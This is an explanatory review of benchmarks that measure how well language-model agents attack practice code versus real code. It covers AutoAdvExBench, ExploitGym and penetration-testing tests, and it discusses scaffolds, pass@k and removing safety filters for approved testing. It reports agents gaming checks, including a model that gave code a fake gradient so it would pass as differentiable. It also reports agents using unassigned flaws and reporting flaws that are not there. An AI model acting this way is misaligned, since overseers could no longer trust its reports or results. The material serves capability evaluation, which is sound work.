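# Will language models become as good at attacking real code as at attacking practice code?

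## How language models attack code and how they are tested

Language models are much better at attacking code written as an exercise than code written for other purposes. In *AutoAdvExBench* (July 2025), Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues tested models against defenses that protect image-recognition systems from doctored pictures. Their strongest combination of models broke 87% of the homework-style defenses but only 37% of the real ones. Models have improved a great deal since then, and the question is whether the gap closes as they improve.

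### From a model to an agent

Companies use penetration testing, which means authorized break-ins, to find their own weak spots. A language model on its own only produces text, so in early attempts to use one for this work, a human operator had to run each command the model proposed and report the result back to it (He, Dong and colleagues, *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing*, 2026).

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so that it can read files, run code and react to the results without an operator. The program around the model, called the scaffold, supplies the tools and instructions, feeds each result back to the model and enforces the limits on the run. Some scaffolds are ordinary programming products, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI. Others are used for only one test.

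The choice of scaffold matters a lot. In the first version of their study, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that existing coding agents broke none of the defenses. The researchers then wrote a scaffold that divided the job into four steps and gave the model a tool to check whether it had completed each one, and some attacks succeeded. A success rate therefore measures a model and its scaffold together. When a newer model is tested with a better scaffold, the score alone doesn't show how much of the improvement came from each.

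*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) is a test built from 898 flaws in real software. In each task, the agent gets a short instruction describing the environment and the goal, the source code of a program, a description of one known flaw, and an input that triggers it. A running copy of the program, the target, sits in a separate environment with a secret string that the agent has no permission to read. The agent studies the code, writes an attack, runs it, checks the result and tries again. It can have the target reset if something breaks. With GPT-5.5, this loop took an average of about 375 calls to the model per task.

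An agent that finds the string submits it, and the test software checks the value. For the attempt to count as a success, a second agent must also read the record of the whole run and judge that the attack used the assigned flaw, since agents quite often find an easier way in. Each attempt has a two-hour limit.

### Finding a flaw and using it

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that could let someone do what they should not be able to do. An exploit is an input or program that uses the vulnerability to do actual harm, such as running unauthorized code. Many vulnerabilities first show up as a crash, when an odd input makes the program write outside the memory it should use. The crash disrupts the program but does not by itself give an attacker passwords or control of the machine. Getting from the crash to control can take an expert far longer than finding the crash, and some flaws never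 lead to an exploit.

An attacker needs both a vulnerability and an exploit that uses it. A model can be good at finding vulnerabilities but not at writing exploits, or the reverse. When OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it reported that the model had found bugs in the browsers Chromium and Firefox, and some building blocks of an exploit, but had not produced a complete working exploit by itself.

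Much of the difficulty in the second half comes from mitigations, general protections that make flaws harder to exploit without removing them. Memory randomization puts a program's code and data at unpredictable addresses, so an attacker does not know where to find them. A sandbox confines a program, so an attacker who takes it over does not get access to the rest of the machine. Test results depend considerably on whether these protections are on. Wang and colleagues ran their main experiment with them off, then repeated the successful attacks with them on, and most failed.

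Security experts also classify vulnerabilities by who knows about them. A zero-day is unknown to the software's maintainers, who have had zero days to fix it. An N-day has been disclosed, but not everyone has patched it. To use a zero-day, an attacker has to find the vulnerability and write an exploit for it. With an N-day, someone else has already found the vulnerability, and the public description or the patch often points to the faulty code. The attacker still has to write the exploit and find a victim who hasn't installed the update.

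Tests differ in which parts of an attack they measure. ExploitGym gives the agent a known flaw and measures whether it can exploit it. The security company Irregular runs a test called FrontierCyber. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* explains that the test gives the model current off-the-shelf software or hardware and a goal, with no planted vulnerability and no prepared route. Some tasks may require finding a new flaw, while others allow the model to use a known flaw in a realistic configuration.

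### Capture-the-flag challenges

Most testing began with capture-the-flag challenges (CTFs), which are easier than attacking real code. A CTF is a security puzzle with a planted flaw, which the player solves by retrieving a secret string called the flag. The format comes from human training and competition. Cybench, a widely used set of 40 CTFs, consists of puzzles that their makers designed to train security professionals.

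Evaluators started using CTFs because the programs are small and run on an ordinary computer, attempts are short, and grading only requires checking whether the flag matches. Few other security tasks are so easy to grade. A real break-in has no preset answer to check, and testing one requires a target that somebody is willing to have broken into. Carlini and colleagues therefore describe CTFs as a proxy, since evaluators measure the ability to solve CTFs and hope that it correlates with the ability to attack real systems.

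Developers can also use the automatic check to train a model, by letting it attempt a challenge many times and rewarding the runs that end with the right flag. He and colleagues reviewed 81 papers and found that CTF platforms are now used for both testing and training. They warn that a pass-or-fail score cannot show whether an agent has become more skilled or has only adapted to the test, and that CTF-style tests tend to overestimate what agents can do in the real world.

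A test can use flags and still have models attack real code. ExploitGym, for example, puts its flags behind flaws that occurred in real projects. The reason someone wrote the code is what matters for the gap between attacking practice code and attacking real code.

Companies and governments care about CTF scores because these scores can give early warning of danger. An agent that cannot solve a small puzzle known to contain a flaw is unlikely to get far attacking a bank, so rising scores were a reason to investigate further. OpenAI built CTFs into its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, which has a High and a Critical level for cybersecurity. It assessed the High level using an internal set of CTFs and CVE-Bench, a set of known flaws in web applications. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it has since retired both because they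 are saturated, meaning that the best scores are too close to the maximum to separate models.

A model reaches the Critical level if it can find and exploit zero-days in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. No teaching exercise can establish that a model has either ability. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that OpenAI said in August 2026 it was delaying its Astra model after safety testing showed critical hacking abilities.

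Governments have begun to run their own tests. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) reported that US agencies had until 1 August 2026 to set up a classified process for benchmarking the most advanced models. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, already tests models, and had expected its hardest test to remain unsolved "for a lot longer" than it did. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in five hours, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026).

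### What goes into a score

The meaning of a result such as "the model succeeded on 40% of tasks" depends on which flaws evaluators include, how much help they give, and what they count as success. Wang and colleagues count only attacks that run unauthorized code, while ExploitBench, a test on flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine, gives partial credit for up to 16 intermediate achievements. Two tests with the same name can also differ. OpenAI used a revised ExploitGym that had 869 tasks instead of 898 and was cut off from the internet, so its percentages are not exactly comparable with the original ones.

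Results also depend on the attempt budget, which is the time, computation and number of tries the agent gets. A tight limit can hide ability, and it hides more in some models than in others. When Wang and colleagues extended the limit from two hours to six, Claude Opus 4.6 gained almost nothing, having stalled within the first half hour, while Claude Mythos Preview kept finding exploits. OpenAI removed the time limit for its own run and instead capped the number of tokens, which are the word fragments that models read and write.

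The number of tries has a larger effect than one might expect. Evaluators write pass@1 for the success rate on a single try and pass@4 for the share of tasks solved at least once in four. If an agent has probability *p* of solving a task on each try, and the tries are independent, its chance of solving it at least once in *k* tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If a hypothetical agent solves each practice task with probability 0.8 and each real task with probability 0.3, its success rates on one try differ by 50 percentage points. With four tries per task, it would solve 99.8% of practice tasks and 76% of real ones at least once, so the gap would shrink to 24 points with no change in the agent's skill. Actual task sets mix easy tasks with some that the agent would fail on every try, so repeated attempts help less than a calculation from the average success rate suggests. They still help in practice.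 On CyScenarioBench, a set of ten long attack scenarios, Irregular measured an average success rate of 59% for GPT-6 Astra, but the model solved nine of the ten at least once.

Which number is more relevant depends on whether the attacker can fail unnoticed. The best of many tries applies to an attacker who can retry quietly on a private copy of the software. If the first failure sets off an alarm, the attacker's success rate will be closer to pass@1.

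Finally, evaluators choose whether to leave the safeguards on. Commercial models have filters that block requests for help with attacks, and the models are also trained to refuse some of these requests. Researchers who want to know what a model can do ask the developer to switch the filters off, which both OpenAI and Anthropic allow for approved security work. The learned refusals stay in place, so the results can still understate the model's ability.

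GPT-5.5's results on ExploitGym depended heavily on whether its filters were on and what counted as a success. With the filters off, it captured 210 flags, but only 120 counted as successes because in the other 90 cases it got in through a different flaw from the one assigned. With OpenAI's default filters on and the default instructions, it had no successes, which indicates what an ordinary customer could get it to do. The results without filters are more relevant to whether the gap between practice code and real code shrinks with better models, because they reflect what the model can do.

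### The models

Most of the evidence concerns eleven models from two companies, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes GPT.

| Release | Model | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | OpenAI |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic |
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic |
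| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | OpenAI |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview (selected organizations only) | Anthropic |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | OpenAI |
| June 2026 (preview), July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI |

The 87% and 37% figures are from July 2025, when Opus 4 was current, so everything below the Opus 4 row came out after the original finding.

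Sonnet is Anthropic's mid-sized line and Opus a larger one, so the step from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4 is a change of size as well as generation. Sol was the flagship of the GPT-5.6 family, but by November it was the name of the everyday model and Astra that of the stronger one, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026). Newer models are not always better attackers. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 7 ExploitGym tasks, while its predecessor, Opus 4.6, solved 15. Wang and colleagues found that Opus 4.7 often stopped early after deciding that a flaw was not exploitable.

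## The 2025 experiment on teaching code and research code

The figures of 87% and 37% come from attacks on image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into categories such as "frog" or "truck". Researchers who invent ways to protect these classifiers often publish their code, and two experts had rewritten some such defenses as exercises for students. Carlini and colleagues therefore had practice code and real code that call for the same kind of attack.

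### Adversarial examples and defenses

An adversarial example is a picture that someone has changed slightly so that a classifier puts it in the wrong category, although a person would still see a frog. Let *f* be the classifier, *x* a picture and *y* its correct category. The attacker looks for a perturbation *δ*, a set of small changes to the pixels, such that

*f*(*x* + *δ*) = *ŷ*, with *ŷ* ≠ *y* and ‖*δ*‖∞ ≤ *ε*

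‖*δ*‖∞ is the largest change to any single pixel value, and *ε* is the limit on that change. Without a limit, the attacker could paste a picture of a truck over the frog. Pixel values run from 0 to 1. Carlini and colleagues set *ε* to 8/255, about 3% of that range, for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of color photographs. They set it to 0.3 for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, because digits stay legible under much larger changes. Both values are standard in the field.

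A defense is a classifier built to give the right answer for both *x* and *x* + *δ*, whichever *δ* the attacker picks within the limit. Some researchers use adversarial training, which means training the classifier on correctly labeled adversarial examples. Others add a second classifier to detect and reject doctored pictures, or "purify" each picture before classifying it to try to remove the perturbation.

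Most defenses against adversarial examples have failed once an expert attacked them seriously. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), Carlini and Wagner got past ten detection methods, and Athalye and colleagues then got around seven of nine defenses from a single 2018 conference. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen more, even though the inventors had tried to attack them too. Adversarial training, the main exception, still holds up reasonably well but makes the classifier less accurate on ordinary pictures.

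These experts used adaptive attacks, which they fitted to one particular defense. The standard automatic tool, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), is AutoAttack, which runs a fixed set of attacks and may not include any that suit the defense at hand. Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". A year later, in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, Yao, Bielik and colleagues had a program search for such attacks by combining reusable building blocks. In *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian*, Carlini (2023) had GPT-4 write all the code for an attack that completely broke a recent defense, but a human expert still told the model what to write.

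AutoAdvExBench involves no human expert. Carlini and colleagues considered the task hard but feasible, because experts find these defenses much easier to break than ordinary security systems. Breaking a single defense no longer counts as a research contribution, and published attacks usually break eight or more at once.

### Where the two sets of code came from

To find real defenses, Carlini and colleagues started with almost all of the 612,495 papers posted to the preprint server arXiv over ten years. A simple statistical filter reduced these to just over 10,000 that might concern adversarial machine learning. GPT-4o, instructed to keep a paper when in doubt, then picked out 1,652 possible defenses. The researchers dropped papers with no link to code, checked the rest by hand and kept 211 that definitely proposed a defense, came with code and differed enough from one another. They required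 variety because dozens of papers offer small variants of adversarial training, and an attack on one variant would probably work on the others.

Then they tried to run the code. Most of it did not work after a few hours of effort, typically because it needed outdated software libraries or came without instructions. They got the defenses from 46 papers running, using code from 40 repositories. This gave them 51 implementations, because some papers propose several defenses and some defenses exist both in the inventors' version and in someone else's.

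The 51 defenses are therefore the ones that experts managed to get running, and they are probably tidier than research code in general. If the researchers had kept the code that would not run, the models would presumably have scored lower on real code and the gap would have been wider.

The practice code consists of 24 implementations from a self-study course that Carlini and Alexey Kurakin published at Google in 2020. Like the research code, it implements defenses from the research literature, but they rewrote these to be as simple and easy to analyze as possible. Both sets of targets are therefore of the same kind, and the biggest intended difference is how the code is written.

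The comparison is still not perfectly controlled. Nobody rewrote the 51 research defenses for students, so the two groups may differ in more than style. The practice set may also contain fewer than 24 distinct defenses. In the detailed results, 22 of the 24 form eleven pairs with identical accuracy, to three decimal places, before any attack. Many of these pairs are probably two versions of one defense. The four defenses that no model broke in the March 2025 tests form two of the pairs.

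### What counts as breaking a defense

The agent receives the defense's source code, the limit *ε* and 1,000 pictures. It can also receive the paper that describes the defense, but in early trials the paper did not help and sometimes hurt, since the models got stuck long before the description would have been useful. The agent may use any method to alter the pictures, but the changes must stay within the limit. It then returns the pictures, and the grader runs the defended classifier on them and counts how many it still gets right.

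An attack succeeds if

accuracy under attack < ½ × accuracy on the original pictures

One defense in the set, k-winners-take-all, classified 85% of the original pictures correctly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cut that to 2%, a clear success. Against TRADES, a form of adversarial training, the same model cut accuracy from about 85% to 57%. That attack fooled the classifier on more than a quarter of the pictures, but it counts as a failure because 57% is more than half of 85%.

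This rule affects the size of the gap, because some of the real defenses may be impossible to break under it. *Auto-ART* (2026) lists ten classifiers from a public ranking of defenses on CIFAR-10, and the best of them still gets 70.69% of pictures right under strong attack. Bringing such a classifier below half of its original accuracy, which is at most 50%, would take a far better attack than the known ones. Several of the 51 real defenses also rely on adversarial training. The best attacks any model found against five of them left accuracy between 57% and 63%. The course defenses, by contrast, are meant for students to practice breaking.

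If ten of the 51 defenses were unbreakable by this standard, a number chosen only for illustration, the best possible score on real code would be 80%. If the July ensemble's 37% stands for 19 defenses, it would have broken 46% of the 41 breakable ones. The gap to its 87% on practice code would shrink from 50 points to about 41, which is still large.

### The four steps of an attack

Carlini and colleagues first asked models to write the attacks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and o1 (an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering) failed on every defense, even with eight attempts each. When the researchers let the models run their code, read the errors and try again up to 30 times, the three models together broke three defenses. Breaking a defense takes several difficult steps in a row, and the models rarely completed them all without guidance.

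The four steps in the researchers' own scaffold are the ones a human expert would take. They focus on the gradient, a list of numbers, one for each pixel value, describing how the classifier's error would change if that value went up a little. With a useful gradient, an attacker knows which way to change each pixel value.

1. The agent gets the defense to run as one function that takes a picture and returns a probability for each category. Programmers call this a forward pass.
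2. It makes that function differentiable, so that software can compute a gradient. Some defenses need no extra work here, but for others this is the hardest part of the attack.
3. It changes the pictures once in the direction of the gradient. This very simple attack, the Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM), mainly serves to check that the gradient is useful.
4. It repeats the change in many small steps, a method known as projected gradient descent (PGD). The resulting pictures are the ones that the grader scores.

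The table gives the number of real defenses, out of 51, on which each model completed each step. It includes o3-mini, a smaller OpenAI reasoning model.

| Step completed | GPT-4o | o1 | o3-mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward pass | 12 | 18 | 14 | 15 | 31 |
| Differentiable | 9 | 14 | 12 | 12 | 22 |
| Single-step attack | 6 | 9 | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| Repeated attack | 5 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 11 |
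| Average accuracy left | 72.7% | 76.6% | 78.5% | 67.2% | 63.5% |

Returning the pictures unchanged leaves an average accuracy of 85.8%, so even the best model did limited damage overall. The counts for the middle steps involve some judgment about whether a gradient is "useful", but the final count does not.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed on 40 of the 51 defenses, and half of those failures came at the first step, where it could not get the code to run in the required form. It broke more defenses than Claude 3.5 Sonnet only because it got about twice as many running. Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 11 of the 31 defenses that it got running, or 35%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 6 of 15, or 40%.

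Much of the difficulty with real code was ordinary software engineering, and developers of language models work hard to make their models better at that for commercial reasons unrelated to security. Better coding skills are therefore a reason to expect the gap to narrow. They would have been a much weaker reason if the failures had come mostly at the last two steps.

### Why the attacks failed

The first step failed most often because a defense altered the pictures with complicated code in plain Python, which the model could not convert into the operations that machine-learning software needs. Some defenses use randomness, so they give slightly different answers each time. With a few of these, the model had a correct version but discarded it because its outputs did not exactly match the original's.

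Nearly all of the failures at the second step involved a part of the defense that had no gradient and no obvious differentiable substitute. A model could also produce a worthless gradient. In one case, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrapped the entire troublesome operation in a block and gave it a made-up gradient that just returned the sum of the pixels. The function now passed as differentiable, but its gradient gave no information about how to fool the classifier, so the attack failed at the third step.

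Once the single-step attack worked, the repeated one usually did too. The exceptions were defenses with obfuscated gradients, where the gradient exists but does not lead toward an adversarial example. This problem is well known, and it is the most common reason why inventors wrongly believe their defenses work. Human experts have known how to deal with it since 2018, but the model never found a fix.

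The age of the code also made a big difference. Sixteen of the 51 defenses use version 1 of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library. Version 2, which is quite different, replaced it in 2019. No model broke any of the sixteen. In the recorded runs, the models kept calling functions that do not exist in version 1 and spent most of their time on the resulting errors. Without these sixteen defenses, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rate on real code would be 31% instead of 22%.

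Carlini and colleagues note that models would have to overcome this weakness to be useful elsewhere in security, where old libraries are common. But the weakness is rather shallow. A model that confuses two versions of a library lacks some specific knowledge or the habit of looking things up, and neither problem seems permanent.

### Results by model

Carlini and colleagues' March 2025 version covers models up to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and their July version adds Claude Opus 4 and an ensemble, which combines several agents. In the table, the practice counts for GPT-4o and o1 are tallied from the detailed results for each defense, and the gaps for the first four models are calculated from the counts before rounding.

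| Model | Practice code | Real code | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2 of 24 (8%) | 5 of 51 (10%) | −1 |
| o1 | 6 of 24 (25%) | 3 of 51 (6%) | 19 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18 of 24 (75%) | 6 of 51 (12%) | 63 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13 of 24 (54%) | 11 of 51 (22%) | 33 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% | 49 |
| Strongest ensemble | 87% | 37% | 50 |

GPT-4o has no gap because it could hardly break anything. The gap was widest for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had become good at attacking practice code but not real code. It fell by almost half with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then rose again with Opus 4. Success on real code rose with each new Claude model, from 12% to 22% to 30%, so the reversal comes entirely from the practice results, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet did surprisingly badly. There were only 24 practice defenses, some of them near-duplicates, so a few lucky or unlucky runs can change the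 practice success rate a lot.

The practice scores also predicted the real ones poorly. Carlini and colleagues stress the comparison between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Opus 4, which scored 75% and 79% on the exercises, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many real defenses.

Carlini and colleagues report different success rates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on real code. The March version gives 13% in the summary and 6 of 51 (about 12%) in the discussion. A chart caption gives 9 of 51, or 17%. The July version gives 13% again. The model's drop from teaching code to real code is therefore 58 to 63 points, the largest of any model whichever figure is used. The July summary gives only percentages. The ensemble's 87% and 37% fit 21 of 24 and 19 of 51, but Opus 4's 30% doesn't match any whole number out of 51.

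Reasoning models, including o1, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning mode on, generally did worse than the others. Carlini and colleagues suspect that the scaffold was the cause, since other researchers had also found that reasoning models need a quite different one. Having o3-mini advise Claude 3.5 Sonnet after every five actions also lowered the success rate. At least some of the low scores on real code may therefore reflect how people were using the models in early 2025.

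Different models broke different defenses, which is why an ensemble does better than its members. The models in the March version together broke 14 real defenses, three more than the best single model. Three of the 14 were broken only by Claude 3.7 Sonnet in reasoning mode, although its overall record was weaker. The ensemble's 37% is therefore closer to a best-of-many score than to one model's result in one run, and Opus 4's 30% is the better figure for a single model.

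The attacks were cheap, averaging $0.51 per defense with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and $3.74 with o1. A run through all 75 defenses took between one and a little over two days on a machine with one graphics processor. The benchmark sets no limit on time, money or failed attempts, so a larger budget might well have raised the scores.

### What the results can be generalized to

Carlini and colleagues list several limits of their experiment. One is that other researchers had already published attacks on some of the defenses, and a model might have seen these in its training data. That could inflate the scores on real code and make the gap between practice code and real code look too small. The researchers were not very worried about this, partly because the scores were low anyway. They also gave the model the published attack paper, and its success rate hardly improved.

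The detailed results from March support them. Six of the thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues broke by hand in 2020 are also in AutoAdvExBench. The models broke only two of the six, although a description of how to break all six had been public for years. But this reassurance applies to the models of early 2025, and a newer model might be much better at using an attack it remembers.

An agent can also break many of these defenses by trial and error, without computing a gradient. Such a success doesn't show that the agent can analyze the defense's code, which is the skill the benchmark is supposed to test. Carlini and colleagues expect this problem to matter less over time, because attacks that use the code tend to be stronger.

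A more important limit is that research code differs from production code, the software that companies run for their customers. The inventors of the 51 defenses wrote them for research papers, so *Auto-ART* is wrong to call them production code. Research code tends to be messier and worse documented, which makes it harder for a model to follow, but it is also far smaller than production software, which can run to hundreds of thousands of lines. Carlini and colleagues conclude that research code is neither strictly harder nor strictly easier to attack than production code. A 37% success rate on research defenses is therefore weak evidence about the success rate against a browser or a bank, even if the gap between practice code and real code turns out to be general.

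The benchmark also tests an unusual kind of attack, breaking image defenses. The internet has comparatively few tutorials on this and thousands on exploiting memory errors, so models might do much better at conventional hacking. Carlini and colleagues reply that ready-made tools already automate the common exploits, and that an unfamiliar task better tests whether a model can work out something new. That is a fair defense of the benchmark as a measure of skill, but the gap could still be smaller or larger for the kinds of attack that most people worry about.

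The researchers also caution that a successful attack on one of their implementations does not prove the underlying idea is worthless, because they may have used poor settings or a simplified version.

### No published results for newer models

Nobody appears to have published AutoAdvExBench results for any model newer than Opus 4. The project's public collection of attack logs, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, stops earlier, at Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In its April 2026 review of the field, *Auto-ART* still cited the 2025 result and proposed a successor benchmark.

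This is a pity, because the benchmark is public, a run costs little, and newer models should be far less prone to the most common failures. Running GPT-6.2 Astra on the same 75 defenses would be the most direct test of whether the gap has closed. Without that run, the evidence has to come from other benchmarks, which use different practice code and different real code.

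## What makes real code harder to attack than practice code

In AutoAdvExBench, the practice code and the real code differ mainly in how they are written. With both, the agent knows which program to attack and can try as often as it likes. A criminal attacking a company also has to find a weak machine among hundreds of others without anyone noticing. Many tests that evaluators call realistic include only some of these difficulties, so their results are hard to compare without knowing which ones each test includes.

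### Eight properties of a real target

A typical attack on a real system differs from a typical exercise in eight ways.

- The authors did not write the code for analysis. They wanted it to do a job, and nobody has simplified it or removed the parts that have nothing to do with the flaw.
- The code is large and often old. Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *CyberBinGym*, built a test from 100 flaws in widely used open-source software, and the median program has about 2,800 functions. Old code may also need outdated libraries, like the 16 research defenses that no model could break.
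- Nobody promises that a flaw exists. Someone solving a CTF can keep looking, because there is certainly something to find.
- Nobody says where the flaw is. An attacker may start with only a company's name or a range of network addresses.
- Mitigations such as memory randomization are on.
- There are many machines, most of them irrelevant to the attack. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026), a survey of automated penetration testing, covers simulated networks of 25 to 50 machines, on which an agent must keep track of the passwords and privileges it has gained.
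- There is no automatic sign of success, such as a flag.
- Someone is watching, and may block the attacker or repair the flaw.

Style, size and age are properties of the code. The other six factors depend on the situation, so an evaluator can test real code under easy conditions or practice code under hard ones.

A flag gives an attacking agent a clear sign of success and keeps it from stopping after partial progress. Without such a sign, agents tend to report flaws that aren't there, exaggerate minor findings and struggle to tell useful access from noise, according to Wiz Research and Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues (2026), in *CWE-bench*, call offensive success "self-certifying", because a working exploit shows that the attack succeeded. But an agent spends most of its time on leads it hasn't yet turned into a working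 exploit.

### Realism and difficulty

A realistic target can be easy to attack. Wiz Research and Irregular describe a real break-in at a customer of Wiz, a cloud-security company. The attacker got in through a management page that was open to the internet and still accepted its default password. A human investigator found the page in about five minutes. An AI agent made about 500 tool calls over an hour and did not find it, because it kept looking for a sophisticated flaw in the three directories the researchers had given it as a starting point. The comparison was somewhat unfair, since the human searched more broadly and had already watched the agent fail.

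Competition puzzles can be hard even though they are artificial and written to be solved. Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) entered agents in five live CTF competitions in 2025 for *CTFusion*. The agents solved only 6.3% of the puzzles on average, even with three tries at each.

Larger programs are not reliably harder to attack either. Wijayadi and colleagues graded their tasks by complexity, based partly on program size. An agent using GPT-5.6 exploited 3 of the 20 simplest targets (15%) and 11 of the 40 most complex (27.5%). Larger programs may give an attacker more to work with after the first crash, but the numbers are small enough that the difference could be due to chance.

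### Which tests have which properties

He et al. sort test environments into challenge platforms, simulated labs and live targets. These categories are too broad here, because a simulated lab can be anything from one machine to a whole network. The table instead sorts five common kinds of test by the eight properties. A container is a package that holds a program and everything it needs to run.

| Property | CTF | Known web flaw in a container | Browser flaw with its description | Simulated network | Current software, nothing planted |
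|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not written for analysis | No | Yes, if rebuilt faithfully | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Large or old | Rarely | Often | Yes | Partly | Usually |
| No promise of a flaw | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| No pointer to the flaw | Partly | Varies | No | Yes | Yes |
| Mitigations on | Varies | Varies | Evaluator chooses | Varies | Usually |
| Many machines | No | Rarely | No | Yes | Varies |
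| No automatic sign of success | No | No | No | No | Partly |
| Someone watching | No | No | No | Sometimes | Rarely |

CTFs are practice code, while browsers and current off-the-shelf software are real code. A simulated network can contain either. The browser flaw is an odd case because the agent has confirmation that the flaw exists but not that anyone could exploit it.

A container built to reproduce a known flaw contains real code only if it runs the original software. *VAST* (2026), a set of attack scenarios based on published flaws, checked whether its containers reproduced the flaws they were supposed to contain, then withdrew seven topics and kept five others only as simplified models. It warns that a working reference exploit doesn't prove that the original flaw is present.

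Evaluators can also plant a new flaw in real code. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues did this for 250 tasks, without telling the agents what kind of flaw to look for or where. The best agent, using Anthropic's recent Claude Opus 5.5, repaired 67% on the first try. The agents were repairing code rather than attacking it, but the result shows that recent agents can often find flaws in real code without being told where to look. However, a planted flaw may be easier to spot than one that the developers overlooked for years.

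### Old and new puzzles

To learn how much each property matters, researchers need paired tests that change one property and keep the rest the same. Lee and colleagues came close to this by giving the same agents two sets of CTF puzzles, one from live competitions and one from a public collection covering 2017 to 2023. The agents' success rate was 14.4% on the public collection and 6.3% in the live competitions. The models were GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, all now well over a year old.

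Both sets are practice code, so real code can't explain the difference between them. One possible cause is contamination, which means that a test's tasks or solutions were in a model's training data. Many of the old puzzles have published solutions. When the researchers told two of the models not to use any prior knowledge of the puzzle, the number of solved puzzles fell from 49 to 35 out of 360, though the instruction may also have discouraged legitimate reasoning. The live puzzles may also have been harder, although a public rating of the competitions suggests that the difficulty was broadly comparable. Lee and colleagues conclude that they cannot separate the two causes. Memory could therefore also be part of the reason agents do better on other practice code than on real code.

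The three models ranked in the same order on both sets, with GPT-4.1 first, Gemini second and Claude third. In AutoAdvExBench, by contrast, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on practice code but worse on real code. This difference makes sense if new puzzles demand more of the same skill, while real code also demands other skills, such as getting messy software to run. But the stable ranking is an average over two scaffolds. With one of them, Gemini came first in the live competitions and the other two models tied, so this is weak evidence that models keep the order of their practice scores.

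### Teaching machines and known flaws

An older comparison is closer to the one in AutoAdvExBench. *AutoPenBench* (Gioacchini, Mellia and colleagues, 2024) includes 22 vulnerable machines resembling exercises from cybersecurity courses and 11 with known flaws in real software. An agent using GPT-4o, which is now two and a half years old, broke into 27% of the teaching machines and 9% of those with real flaws. With human help, it broke into 59% of the teaching machines and 73% of those with real flaws.

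The original gap may have more to do with the length of the tasks than with real code as such. The shortest known solutions average 8 commands for the teaching machines and 13 for the real flaws. Suppose an agent has the same independent chance *q* of getting each command right, so that its success rate on a task of *n* commands is *q*^*n*. A success rate of 27% over 8 commands implies that *q* is about 0.85, and

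0.85^13 ≈ 0.12

That is close to the agent's 9%, which was a single success. The researchers had also chosen only flaws with an exploit in Metasploit, a public collection of attack tools. If a human keeps the agent on track, a ready-made exploit could make attacking a real flaw easier than solving an exercise.

Mai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Shell or Nothing*, later ran AutoPenBench's own agent with newer models and counted the best of five tries. With GPT-5, released in August 2025, the agent broke into 15 of the 22 teaching machines (68%) and 7 of the 11 others (64%), so the gap had almost disappeared. Mai and colleagues suspect contamination, because GPT-5's training data extend to about the time when AutoPenBench and its official solutions came out. But with DeepSeek-V3, a weaker model, the agent also did no better on the teaching machines, breaking into 6 of them (27%) and 4 of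 the others (36%).

### Knowing where to look

AutoPenBench normally gives the agent hints that a real attacker would not have, such as the entry point. Mai and colleagues removed these hints and told the agents only the goal and the range of network addresses. The machines stayed the same, so the comparison isolates the effect of the hints. With hints, their scaffold, TermiAgent, broke into 15 of the 33 machines with each of two models, DeepSeek-V3 and the small open model Qwen3-30B. Without hints, it broke into 8 with DeepSeek-V3 and 10 with Qwen3-30B. An older scaffold fell from 9 to 3 with DeepSeek-V3 and from 7 to 2 with Qwen3-30B.

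Wiz Research and Irregular built ten websites based on real break-ins and tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from 2025, on them. The models solved nine of the ten when given one website at a time. They solved fewer when pointed at the whole domain that hosted the sites, and each success cost 2 to 2.5 times as much, though still under $10, which an attacker could afford. In the whole-domain test, the agents jumped from one site to another without following up promising leads.

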